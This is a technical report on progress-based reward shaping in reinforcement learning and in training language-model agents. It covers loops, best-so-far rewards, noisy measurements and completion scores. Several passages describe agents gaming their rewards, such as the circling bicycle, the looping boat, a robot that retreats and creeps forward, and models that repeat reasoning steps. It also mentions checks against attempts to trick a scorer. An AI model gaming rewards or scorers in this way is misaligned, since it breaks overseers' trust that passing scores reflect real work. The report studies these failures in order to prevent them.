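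Every move in the corridor changes Φ by exactly 1, so the second term is a fixed bonus per move, or a fixed penalty if β is larger than α. A time penalty can offset the bonus. The earlier bicycle example gives 3 points for a forward step and −1 for every step. If a backward step also subtracts β points, a step forward and back totals 1 − β. This total is negative when β is more than 1, but the backward step cancels the 3 points for the forward step only when β is 3.

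### When retreating is cheap

Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate what a loop is worth on their nine-by-nine grid if the agent gets a one-sided reward, with α = 1 and β = 0. With their straight-line potential, one step changes Φ by at most 1/8.5, or 0.118. The agent can only turn or move forward. Shuttling between two neighbouring cells therefore takes six actions: a step, two turns, a step back and two more turns. At γ = 0.99, repeating this for ever is worth:

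```
0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶)  =  about 2.0
```

Reaching the goal in 20 steps gives a task reward of 0.94, or 0.78 when discounted to the start. The one-sided reward for a direct approach adds about 0.9, for a total of roughly 1.7.

The 2.0 is a maximum, because a step changes the distance by a full cell only if the agent is in line with the goal. At the start, in the opposite corner, a step towards the goal gains only 0.08, and shuttling there is worth about 1.4. The agent gets more reward by approaching the goal first and shuttling next to it. From one cell away, entering the goal gives 0.94 + 0.12 = 1.06, while turning round and shuttling gives 1.9. Penalising each retreat by about 43% of the gain from an advance would be enough to make entering the goal the better choice from that cell. None of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's 20 training runs with the one-sided reward learned the task.

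The best-known loop of this kind is the circling bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn two things at once, balancing a simulated bicycle and riding it to a particular place. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, reports that learning only to balance took about 500 falls on average, with a penalty for falling as the only signal. Klassen quotes the researchers as explaining that the agent rode in circles because the reward function did not penalize riding away from the goal, so circling earned reward.

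Suppose the reward is 1 point for each metre the bicycle gains on a distant goal, with no penalty for riding away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, half of each lap brings the bicycle 40 metres closer and the other half takes it 40 metres away, so a lap earns 40 points. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, a lap earns 100. Subtracting 1 point for each metre lost would bring both totals to zero.

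However, circling earns only about a third of a point per metre ridden, compared with 1 point for riding straight. It eventually earns more in total only because the straight ride ends. If the goal is 1,000 metres away and has no reward of its own, this happens after 3.1 kilometres of circling. With strong discounting, the agent should prefer the straight ride until it is close to the goal. The reward for each loop may therefore not fully explain the circling. A steady circle is also a stable way to ride a bicycle, which helps an agent that has only just learned not to fall.

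Murphy's soccer agent, which may learn to touch the ball repeatedly, fits the same formula. Let Φ be 1 while the agent touches the ball and 0 otherwise. If the agent is rewarded for each new touch and loses nothing when contact ends, then α = 1 and β = 0, so it earns a point every time it touches the ball and releases it. Setting β to 1 would remove the incentive to repeat this, but the agent would then lose a point for every pass or shot.

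The ball's position is a better potential. In *Deep Q-Network for AI Soccer* (2022), each player receives a reward whenever the ball has moved closer to the opponent's goal since the previous frame. The reward is 10 times the reduction in distance. If a designer used this rule without an equal penalty for the ball moving back, a team could earn a reward for every forward pass by passing the ball back and forth.

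Some rewards for progress have no corresponding loss. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the reward made going in circles the best policy.

### When retreating is expensive

If β is larger than α, the second term is a penalty for movement. An agent that loses L units of potential on a detour and later regains them loses (β − α)L points overall. This rules out profitable loops, but it can also make the agent give up on a goal it can reach only by a detour.

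In the earlier map, a wall of three cells separates the agent from the goal, and straight-line distance measures progress. On the only route, the agent loses 1.61 units of potential before it gains 3.61. With α = 1, it earns 3.61 − 1.61β by taking this route and 0 by staying at the start. Without discounting or a goal reward, staying becomes the best policy once β exceeds 2.25.

For any route, let D be the agent's net gain in potential from start to goal, L the potential it loses on the way, and R the reward for reaching the goal. Staying put is better than taking the route if:

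```
β  >  α + (αD + R)/L
```

On this map D is always 2, however long the wall is. A longer wall only increases L, which lowers the threshold for β:

| Length of the wall | Potential lost (L) | No goal reward | Goal reward of 1 | Goal reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 1.61 | 2.25 | 2.87 | 8.47 |
| 15 cells | 13.13 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 50 cells | 48.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.25 |

When the agent starts behind the longest wall, counting losses 7% more heavily than gains is enough to keep it at the start, even with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Discounting lowers the thresholds further because the losses come before the gains.

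With the shortest-path distance as the potential, the correct route has no losses, so β does not affect its reward. But an untrained agent makes many wrong moves. In the middle of the corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random is equally likely to gain or lose one cell. With α = 1 and β = 2, it averages −0.5 per step, while standing still gives 0, so the agent may first learn to stop moving.

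Unequal rates also affect games between two teams. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), a team gets a reward of 2 for each point it scores. Whenever one team receives a reward, the other receives a penalty equal to that reward times a multiplier. If each team scores once, the score difference returns to its old value, which closes a loop. Each team's net reward from the loop is 1 with a multiplier of 0.5, which favours an open game, and −2 with a multiplier of 2, which favours a cautious one. The paper reports that the size of the penalty had a huge effect on behaviour, but it does not test whether these net rewards explain the effect.

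### Measurement errors that earn points

So far the program has had the exact value of the potential. A real robot has to use sensors to estimate its distance, and the estimate fluctuates even when the robot stands still. A one-sided reward counts every fluctuation that raises the estimated potential as progress and ignores every one that lowers it.

Suppose each measurement of Φ has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The average of its positive part is that number divided by √(2π):

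```
average reward for standing still  =  √2 × σ / √(2π)  =  σ/√π  =  about 0.56σ per step
```

For general rates, the average is 0.56 × (α − β) × σ, which is zero when the rates are equal. With equal rates and no discounting, the measurement errors also cancel between steps, so the total includes only the error in the last measurement minus the error in the first, however long the episode lasts.

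A small error can outweigh real progress if the agent acts often. Take a robot that measures its position 50 times per second with an error of 5 centimetres and gets 1 point per metre gained. On average, it earns these amounts per second:

| Behaviour | Equal rates | Losses ignored | Losses count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks forward at 1 m/s | 1.00 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| Stands still | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
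| Walks backward at 1 m/s | −1.00 | 0.97 | −2.97 |

When the reward ignores losses, the robot earns almost as much for walking away from the goal as it should earn for approaching it. Walking forward still earns the most reward, but its advantage over standing still falls from 1 point per second to 0.56. The robot can also increase its reward by going where its sensors are least accurate. When losses count double, it has a reason to avoid those places, even if the way to the goal leads through them.

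Errors that change slowly do less harm. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, a one-sided reward gives an agent that stands still an average of 0.18σ per step, compared with 0.56σ if the errors are independent. A designer can also reduce this amount by averaging several measurements before subtracting.

Ignoring all changes below a threshold creates a new loop, because the agent can retreat in steps too small to count and return in one large step that does. The code avoids this if it leaves `previous` unchanged until the potential differs from it by at least the threshold, and then rewards the whole difference, so that small retreats add up until they are large enough to count.

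### Free exploration and caution by other means

The usual reason to reduce β is to let the agent explore without being penalized for moving away from its goal, but with equal rates and no discounting, a detour already does not reduce the total reward. If a robot arm has to move away from its target to reach around a pillar, it regains the lost points when it returns. The negative rewards still come first, however, and may discourage an untrained agent from taking the detour. A potential that takes the obstacle into account removes these early penalties. Another option is to reward the agent only when it exceeds its previous best, so that it is not penalized for retreating or rewarded for regaining the same ground.

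A designer can also keep the guidance out of the reward. Behboudian and colleagues use a 20-by-20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners and a reward of 1 at the goal. Their advice has a value of 1 for any move right or down and 0 for any other move. Without discounting, adding this advice to the reward would give the agent 39 points for taking the direct route of 38 moves and 5,000 for pacing left and right until the limit of 10,000 steps.

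Their method, policy invariant explicit shaping, instead uses advice to bias the agent's choice of actions. The bias is strongest at the start of training, when the agent most needs guidance, and gradually falls to zero. In their experiments, agents learned faster with good advice and still reached the optimal policy with misleading advice.

Andre and Teller achieved something similar in soccer by scoring programs on a ranked list of objectives, which starts with getting near the ball and ends with outscoring the opponent. Each objective outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so no amount of time near the ball can make up for losing the match.

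The usual reason to raise β is safety. On the last step of an episode, an agent with α = 1 and β = 2 should risk losing one unit of progress to gain one only if its chance of success is above two-thirds, compared with one-half when the rates are equal. But the higher β also penalizes harmless steps back more heavily. If the danger is a particular event, such as a fall or a dropped object, a fixed penalty for that event makes the agent careful without adding a penalty for detours.

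A penalty for wasted movement can also be separate from the progress reward. *RL STaR Platform* (2020) trains a simulated rover with a reward proportional to its progress towards a waypoint, positive when it moves closer and negative when it moves away. A constant penalty per step discourages slow driving, and a penalty that grows with the turning rate discourages unnecessary rotation. The designer can adjust either penalty without letting the rover gain net reward by driving in a loop.

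## Paying only for a new best

An ordinary progress difference penalizes an agent for backing out of a dead end, while a one-sided reward lets it earn the same points again and again. A designer can avoid both problems by rewarding the agent only when it gets further than it has been at any earlier point in the episode. The program then stores the highest potential so far, M, instead of the previous potential:

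```
at the start of an episode:
    best = potential(state)

at every step:
    current = potential(state)
    reward  = max(0, current - best)
    best    = max(best, current)
```

If Φ is the negative of a distance and the first line of the code sets `best` to zero, Φ can never exceed `best`, so the agent gets no reward.

Each step's reward is M_{t+1} − M_t, so the undiscounted rewards sum to M_T − M_0. This total is never negative and never exceeds the highest potential in the environment minus the potential at the start. In the corridor, the walker earns 9, the agent that waits in cell 8 earns 8, and the pacing agent earns 5, because cell 5 is the furthest it gets. The pacing agent earns one point for its first trip from cell 4 to cell 5 and nothing for the other 22.

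### The record as part of the state

M is not a function of the state s alone, because an agent in cell 4 may have a record of 4, or of 8 if it has come back from cell 8. If we define the state as the pair (s, M), then M is a potential on this enlarged state, and the best-so-far reward is the ordinary progress difference in M. No action can lower M, so any loop that returns to the same pair earns no reward.

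In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) use this construction for objectives that are not sums, such as the highest value in an episode. They extend the state with the information needed to update the objective, and set each step's reward to the change in the objective. They prove that every policy's expected return then equals the expected value of the original objective. Without discounting, an agent with a best-so-far reward therefore maximizes the expected highest potential of the episode.

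The agent needs to observe M, because the best action can depend on it, as *To the Max* (2024) also points out. Suppose one step remains. A safe action leads to a state with Φ = 6, and a risky one leads to Φ = 10 or Φ = 0 with equal probability. If M is 0, the safe action earns 6 and the risky one averages 5. If M is 6, the safe action earns nothing and the risky one averages 2.

The same method can penalize an agent for its worst moment. Nägele and colleagues trained LunarLander agents with a penalty for their highest speed during the flight. These agents achieved a better trade-off between top speed and the game's other rewards than agents penalized for their squared speed at every step.

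If the best-so-far reward is a hint added to a task reward, its exact form is γM_{t+1} − M_t, with M set to zero at the end of the episode. The policy-invariance theorem by Forbes and colleagues covers this case because it allows potentials that depend on the agent's history. With γ = 0.99, a corridor agent whose record is 8 loses 0.08 on every step without a new best, wherever it is in the corridor.

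### Going back when the path is blocked

In the earlier map with a wall between the agent and its goal, straight-line distance penalized the first three steps of the only route. The best-so-far reward for those steps is zero. It stays at zero until the agent is closer to the goal than it was at the start, which happens two steps before the end. The table gives the discounted totals for the whole detour at γ = 0.99, with no other reward:

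| Length of the wall | Steps before the first reward | Best so far | Ordinary difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 6 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| 15 cells | 30 | 1.47 | −0.25 |
| 50 cells | 100 | 0.73 | −14.1 |

Staying at the start earns 0 under both rewards. The best-so-far reward therefore favours the detour however long the wall is, while the ordinary difference favours staying at the start behind the two longer walls. But an agent behind the longest wall has to take 100 correct steps before it gets any reward or other sign that they were correct.

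The video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* has the same difficulty. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark from 58 levels of three Sonic games. The official score is the change in horizontal position, scaled so that reaching the end of any level gives 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed. For training, they used a wrapper that rewards only increases in the maximum horizontal position, so that agents could backtrack without a penalty. They report a "sizable performance boost" from the wrapper but give no figure.

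In one level, Labyrinth Zone Act 2, the player has to run right, then go back left, then run right again. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get past the furthest point reached before turning back. The agents act about 15 times per second, so they would go 300 to 450 steps without a reward. When the agent should turn back, discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces the next reward to between 1% and 5% of its full value.

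Nichol and colleagues caution that the wrapper gives the agent no information about when or how to go back. Their results are consistent with this. When they trained agents on 47 levels at once, the PPO agents averaged 5,084 points across these levels but only 1,338 on Labyrinth Zone Act 2, and the Rainbow agents averaged 3,152 and 1,421. The scores alone do not show where in the level the agents got stuck.

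A simple script scored higher than PPO, one of the learning algorithms. The script runs right for 100 steps at a time, jumping at random, and goes left for 70 steps whenever its score has not risen. It averaged 1,904 points on the 11 test levels, while PPO trained on each level separately averaged 1,489. PPO had to learn to turn back, which the script does by a fixed rule.

The Sonic agents see only the game screen, which does not show their best progress so far. As a result, the same image can come with a reward on the first visit but not on the second.

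### The closest distance so far

Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023), in *DexPBT*, trained a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand to pick up objects and move them to a target. Two of their reward terms use the closest distance so far:

```
reaching = 50  * max(0, closest hand-to-object distance - current distance)
moving   = 200 * max(0, closest object-to-target distance - current distance)
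```

The second term applies only after the robot has lifted the object 15 centimetres off the table. Each success gives another 1,000 points. The training method then adjusts these starting weights.

The researchers give two reasons for this form: the starting distance limits the total reward, and the robot cannot collect points by staying near the target. An ordinary difference has both properties too, but the best-so-far form lets the robot move away from the target without losing points. The best agent in their largest experiment sometimes moved away by putting the object back on the table, turning it and picking it up again, which was slower but reduced the risk of dropping it. The paper does not compare the two rewards, so it is unclear whether the agent would have learned this strategy with an ordinary difference.

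Petrenko and colleagues include both closest distances in the agent's observation. They also reset the record for each new target. If the code kept the old record, which is 1 centimetre or less after a precise success, the robot would earn almost no reward on the way to the next target.

*APEX* (Wang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that ignores the size of the improvement. A humanoid robot has to climb onto platforms up to 0.8 metres high. Until it reaches its goal, it gets 0 on each step that sets a new best and −1 on every other step. The total reward is minus the number of steps without a new best, so it no longer telescopes to M_T − M_0. Gaining a millimetre avoids the penalty as well as gaining ten centimetres does, so the robot has less reason to leap at the platform. In tests on the physical robot, its torso paused at the edge while it placed a leg, and it completed 44 of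 45 climbs.

The researchers also tried rewarding every step that improved on the previous one, with no penalty for losing ground. The robot learned to retreat abruptly and creep forward again. Because the reward counted improving steps instead of distance, the robot earned more each time it repeated this loop. A reward equal to the change in progress, whether positive or negative, would have cancelled out over the same loop, but the researchers did not include one in the comparison.

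### Keeping credit for lost ground

An agent rewarded only for reaching a new best can then lose all its progress without losing any reward. If reaching the corridor's goal did not end the episode, an agent could walk to cell 9, return to cell 0 and keep its 9 points. Rewarding every change in progress, including losses, would leave it with 0.

In LunarLander, rewarding only a new best would remove the part of the crash penalty that depends on impact speed. A craft hovering 2 metres above the pad has a potential of −30. If it switches off its engines, it hits the ground at 6.3 metres per second with a potential of about −84. The ordinary difference subtracts about 54 points for this, in addition to the fixed 100 for crashing. With the best-so-far reward, the craft would lose only the 100.

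Bushuyeu and colleagues use both forms in their light-bulb benchmark. A separate ladder-climbing exercise rewards new maximum heights, while the full task rewards ordinary differences in progress. They argue that with a best-so-far reward, a robot could carry the old bulb almost to the disposal crate, drop it there and keep nearly all its credit. But their potential measures the distance between the bulb and the crate, so a robot rewarded for ordinary differences would also keep most of its credit after dropping the bulb there. The two rewards differ substantially only if the bulb then moves away from the crate, for instance because the robot carries it off again.

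For climbing, they consider the best-so-far reward safe because a fall ends the episode and has its own penalty. The weights are 500 per metre of new height and 200 for a fall, so, ignoring the smaller terms, a robot that climbs more than 40 centimetres and then falls scores higher than one that never leaves the floor. That may be acceptable during training, since the robot has to attempt the climb to learn it, and a successful climb earns a bonus with a weight of 500.

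If the potential comes from a trained model, the designer also has to check that it falls when the agent loses progress. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to estimate a robot's progress and uses the exact shaping form. It requires the model's predictions to decrease when the robot undoes something it had achieved. If the predictions stayed at their highest value instead, even an ordinary difference between successive predictions would behave like a best-so-far reward.

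In some tasks, losing progress does not matter, because the program can save the best result and return it at the end. One example is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the highest total weight. Barrett, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that moves one point at a time between the groups and can reverse earlier moves. Its reward is the improvement over the best split so far, divided by the number of points. The agent is not penalized for making the split worse, since it may have to do so to find a better one.

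Barrett and colleagues' agent observes how far its current division is from the best it has found, in total weight and in how many points differ. In a variant without these observations, they went back to rewarding ordinary differences, because the agent no longer had the information to predict which moves would earn a reward. This variant did worse than an older method that never reverses a move. The reward and the observations changed together, so the result does not separate their effects.

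They also found that new records become rare after the early part of an episode, so they add a small reward whenever the agent reaches a division that it has not visited before and that no single move can improve. The agent can earn this reward only once per division, so it cannot collect it in a loop.

*Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026) trains on Max-Cut with ordinary differences as rewards but scores agents on the best division found in the episode. The training reward and the score can rank agents differently. Suppose two agents start at a total weight of 0. The first reaches 100 and ends at 60, while the second climbs to 80 and stops. Without discounting, the first agent earns less training reward than the second (60 against 80) but gets a higher score (100 against 80).

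The ordinary difference is better when success depends on the final state, as in parking a car or putting a bulb in a crate. If reaching the goal once is enough, or if any serious loss of progress ends the episode with a large enough penalty, the best-so-far reward lets the agent explore detours without encouraging it to repeat them.

### When measurement errors set the record

With noisy measurements, the record rises even if the agent stands still, because it keeps the luckiest reading. Take the earlier robot, which measures its position 50 times per second with an error of 5 centimetres and earns 1 point per metre. If it does not move, its average totals are:

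| Time standing still | Ordinary difference | Best so far | Losses ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 20 seconds | 0 | 0.16 | 28 |
| 200 seconds | 0 | 0.19 | 282 |

The false reward grows more and more slowly, because each new record is harder to beat. After 20 seconds it is less than 1% of what the robot would earn if the code ignored losses. However, the inflated record hides small improvements. If the robot then moves forward 10 centimetres, only about one reading in nine exceeds the record.

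A single large error does more damage. Suppose one reading is 3 metres too high. The ordinary difference reward gives 3 points and takes them back on the next step. The best-so-far reward gives 3 points, keeps the false record, and then gives almost nothing for the next 3 metres of real progress. Clipping the reward does not help if the code still stores the full reading as the new record.

The designer can instead raise the record by only the clipped reward, replacing the last line of the code with `best = best + reward`. If the limit is 0.1 per step, the faulty reading then earns 0.1 points, and only 10 centimetres of real progress go unrewarded. The designer can also compare the record with the lowest of the last five readings, so that one high reading cannot set a new best. This delays the reward for real progress by a few steps, and the agent would need those five readings in its observation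 to predict the reward.

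## Completion scores: language-model agents and rewards written by models

When a language model repairs a program, code can often measure how much of the task the model has finished, even though there is no distance to a goal. The measure may be the share of tests passed, the share of subtasks done, or the overlap with a reference solution. Suppose three of ten tests pass at the start, seven after the first edit, five after the second and eight after the third. The changes in progress are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.3, which add up to 0.5.

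### How a language model learns from whole attempts

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the state is everything written so far plus any files the model has changed. A checking program scores the finished attempt, usually as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The group-based training method from the start of the report is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and each failure's is −0.58. If all four fail, all four advantages are 0.

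If we add a quarter of the final completion score to each reward, four failed attempts that end at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The quarter doesn't affect these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A small weight keeps progress rewards small compared with the reward for success, but in a group where every attempt fails, they determine the whole update. Hu and colleagues, who use this weight, therefore stress that the score has to match the task. They cite an experiment by Yu Wang (2026) in which agents collapsed under GRPO because the added reward didn't match the task.

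### Step scores that grow with every step

Earlier work often rewarded each reasoning step for being sound, whether or not it brought the solution closer. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that adding up such scores encouraged models to repeat steps. If each sound step scores 0.9, ten steps score 9 in total, and ten more that restate the obvious raise the total to 18. As with the level reward in the corridor, the model gets more reward by continuing.

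Two proposed remedies put an upper limit on the sum of the scores. "Clip" lowers the scores and caps them at zero, so an extra step can't raise the total. "Delta" uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward, so the intermediate scores cancel. But a step can be sound without being useful, so a difference in soundness doesn't measure progress. More recent work scores completion instead of soundness.

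### Credit for a half-built database

Hu and colleagues' Tev project trains agents on 1,170 long computer tasks. In one, the agent must turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database. The program that generates the task starts from the correct database and then corrupts copies of the data in known ways, so it also has every correct intermediate result.

The completion score Φ is a weighted sum of scores for the parts of the work, such as the table structure, the sales records and the summary figures. No part can score higher than the lowest-scoring part it depends on, so a correct summary built on a wrong sales table scores 0. If the agent overwrites a correct table with a bad one, Φ falls. Before accepting a task, the researchers check that 14 attempts to trick the scorer all score 0.

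To see how much information this adds, they ran 24 groups of eight attempts on versions of the database task. None of the 192 attempts earned the success reward, so GRPO would have learned nothing with that reward alone. But the final value of Φ varied within every group, and attempts typically stopped at 0.05, 0.26, 0.69, 0.78, 0.90 or 1. An attempt can reach 1 and still fail if the agent runs out of space for text before it submits its work.

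The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model with this reward and, separately, with a success-only reward on the same tasks. On 18 separate computing and maths tasks, the model trained with progress rewards had an average partial score of 0.29. The model trained with success rewards alone scored 0.25, no better than before training. Success-only training also took 16.7 GPU-hours per training step instead of 9.0, because the code discards groups with equal rewards and runs new ones. However, with five tries per task, the progress-reward model solved two tasks and the success-only model solved one, a difference too small to mean much.

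A third version used Φ itself as the reward on every turn. It had the same average score of 0.29, but its attempts were longer and more of them ran out of space before submission. That fits the usual problem with level rewards, although this version also left later rewards out of the evaluation of each turn, so the comparison involves two changes.

A larger, 27-billion-parameter model solved three tasks before training with progress rewards and five afterward. Hu and colleagues report no results on these tasks for the same model trained with success-only rewards, so the gain could come from the new training tasks, the progress rewards, or both.

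### Points from a reference solution

Maths problems rarely come with a program that can grade a partial solution. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) instead use one reference solution per problem in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. A language model breaks the reference into points, such as "the average number of teachers per school is 8", and a second model judges which points an attempt has reached. The code cuts each attempt into segments and rewards each segment for the number of new points it reaches.

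Once an attempt has derived a point, that point counts as reached even if the model's later steps lead elsewhere. The count therefore never falls, and deriving the same result twice earns nothing extra, as with a best-so-far reward.

A correct solution might take a different route from the reference and miss some of its points. If there are ten points including the answer, a failed attempt that follows the reference almost to the end scores nine, while a correct solution might score only four. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues also give credit for every point that a later one has made unnecessary, so reaching the answer always scores ten.

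They tested the method on artificial word problems that need 8, 16 or 24 operations, with attempts cut into four segments. The table gives the success rates after training:

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Soundness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
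| Points, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The advantage of rewarding points appears on the longer problems. This makes sense, because complete success quickly becomes rare as problems get longer. A model that solves each of 20 independent parts half the time solves all 20 in only about one in a million attempts, but it solves ten parts per attempt on average.

All methods in the table except the first used the success reward along with the points. When Fu and colleagues removed the success reward from the segment version at 24 operations, success fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the untrained model's 5.7%. They found that this reward taught the model to format its answers and finish within the length limit. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, also reduced success, to 7.1%.

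A harder test used 382 maths problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 tries at a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training used half that limit, and no attempt succeeded during training with success-only GRPO. When allowed 16,384 tokens after training, the model solved 3.5% of problems per try, while the model trained with success-only GRPO stayed at 0.4%. With eight tries per problem, the figures were 14.8% and 2.3%.

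### What the kept final potential gives up

Both projects leave the final potential in the total, because setting it to zero would again give all failed attempts the same total. As a result, they lose the guarantee that the ranking of policies stays the same.

Hu and colleagues' reward preserves part of the guarantee. A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so the best possible attempt is still a success. But a trained model succeeds only some of the time, so its average reward also depends on the completion scores of its failed attempts. Suppose one model succeeds in 50% of attempts and its failures have an average completion score of 0.9, while another succeeds in 55% and its failures score 0. The first earns 0.74 on average and the second 0.69, so training favours the less successful model.

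Hu and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. With a weight of a quarter, the reward can favour a less successful model only if the gap in success rates is below 20 percentage points. The limit shrinks as the weaker model's success rate rises, and is 10 points if that model succeeds half the time.

Fu and colleagues prove that their reward has the same best policies as the success reward, provided that some policy always reaches the answer. If a complete solution earns 10 points and there is no added success reward, a model that solves three in ten problems and gets nowhere on the rest averages 3 points, while one that always stops just short averages 9. A model that always reaches the answer would earn 10, but if the length limit makes that impossible, the model that never finishes may be the best one under this reward.

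Preferring near-misses isn't always bad in training. At the shorter token limit in the hard maths test, almost no attempt could succeed, so the reward came from intermediate points. The model trained this way did about as well in the longer final test as one trained at 8,192 tokens. Fu and colleagues observed that the 8,192-token model tended to guess an answer early and stop, and they suspect the pressure to finish in time caused this.

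### When +1 and −1 do not cancel

Telescoping describes the sum of the rewards, but the learner doesn't always use that sum. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the update as a sum over tokens, where each term is the token's credit times the change to the model that would make that token more likely. Standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, but rewarding individual steps can make the credit differ between tokens.

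Suppose an agent writes a correct file, for a reward of +1, and then deletes it, for −1. The total is zero. What the model learns depends on how the code turns these rewards into credit:

| Credit for each step | Writing the file | Deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Its own reward | +1 | −1 |
| Sum of rewards from this step on | 0 | −1 |

In the second row, the update makes writing the file more likely and deleting it less likely. These are two different actions, so the changes don't cancel even though the credits add up to zero.

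Crediting each step with only its own reward is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. Suppose the reward is the change in the number of passing tests, and an agent has to rearrange some code, breaking three tests, before it can make an edit that fixes five. The first edit gets −3 and becomes less likely, even though the two edits together leave two more tests passing. Crediting each edit with the sum of its own and all later rewards gives them +2 and +5, which encourages both.

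Hu and colleagues use the third rule, under which the telescoping argument still holds on average. The rewards from a given step onward sum to the final potential minus the potential before that step. As in the proof of policy invariance, the subtracted potential is the same for every next action, so it changes individual updates but favours no action on average.

Comparing attempts can still undervalue later turns. If an attempt's completion score rises from 0 to 1 in four equal steps, the sums of rewards from each turn onward are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The last two sums are below the average of 0.625, so those turns look bad even though all four made the same progress. Hu and colleagues therefore compare each turn with the same-numbered turn of other attempts. When they instead used one average for all turns, the average score dropped only from 0.29 to 0.28.

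Fu and colleagues' results give clearer evidence that credit assignment matters. Their whole-attempt and segment versions reward the same points, but the whole-attempt version did better on the shortest problems and the segment version did better on the longer ones.

Singh and colleagues found that giving too much weight to credits for progress can reduce accuracy. They cut each maths solution into six segments, had the model finish the solution several times from each cut, and estimated the potential there from its success rate. In one study they shifted the segment credits to average zero within each solution, so the credits added nothing to its total. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of ordinary GRPO with weights up to 1, but was 12.4 points lower with a weight of 5. The credits still pointed towards better solutions, but the model's output became more random and drifted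 far from where it started, which is consistent with optimising an imperfect measure too strongly.

Estimating a potential this way also takes a lot of extra text generation. In a separate set of runs, the extra solutions made up 91% of all generated text. The method led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but trailed it by 14.3 points for the same amount of text and by 7.8 points for the same training time. A scorer like Tev's doesn't need the extra solutions because it only inspects files. Another option is a learned estimate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one in *Length Value Model* that predicts how much text an answer still needs, but they leave its use in reinforcement learning to future work.

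### Letting a language model judge progress

A language model can also supply the potential itself. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) give an existing model a list of milestones for a task and ask which one an agent has reached. They write the list once per task, from the task's description and one successful example, and don't train the model any further.

Seven models were tested on two text-based environments. When asked which of two situations was further along, the models were right 92.5% of the time on average. Placing a single situation on the list was harder. The models did this correctly 74.7% of the time, while random guessing would have been right at most 20% of the time. Agents trained on the resulting differences succeeded more often than agents trained on success alone in every configuration tested.

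Because one in four of the judge's placements is wrong, the choice of credit rule matters again. If the judge places one intermediate state too high, the agent gains a false reward and loses it a step later. Without discounting, the two errors cancel in the total for the attempt, but if each step gets only its own reward, both steps receive the wrong credit.

Zhao and colleagues choose a rule between the extremes. Their reward uses the exact form with γ, but they discount later rewards by γρ instead of γ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A step gets only its own reward at ρ = 0 and the full discounted sum at ρ = 1. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a step in a long attempt gets half the next potential, a quarter of the one after and so on, minus the current potential. The same weighted average appears when a designer leaves out the discount factor, but Zhao and colleagues use it on purpose to favour early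 progress.

### Letting a language model write the potential

Asking a model to judge progress at every step is slow, so for robot control it makes more sense to have the model write a progress function once, as code. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o split a task into subtasks such as "Move to object" and "Grasp object". GPT-4o then writes one function that identifies the current subtask from the robot's state and another that combines progress on all subtasks into Φ. The training code uses Φ for exact shaping and adds a bonus for success.

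The language model writes the progress function Φ but not the reward itself, so a poor Φ can slow learning but can't change the best policy, provided Φ is bounded and zero at terminal states. Suppose Φ measures progress on the current subtask from 0 to 1 but leaves out credit for finished subtasks. Φ then drops from 1 to 0 when the robot reaches the object and starts to grasp it, so the robot gets a penalty for reaching the object. Finishing the task is still the best policy, but an untrained robot may learn to stay away from the object.

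Because the subtask depends only on the current state, Φ can also fall when the robot drops an object. A program that only ticked off finished subtasks would not register the drop.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms, with five training runs per task. On two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the competing methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. One competitor, Text2Reward, has a language model write the complete reward function with human feedback. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Zhang and colleagues' robot also receives a description of its current subtask as input.

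### When the model writes the whole reward

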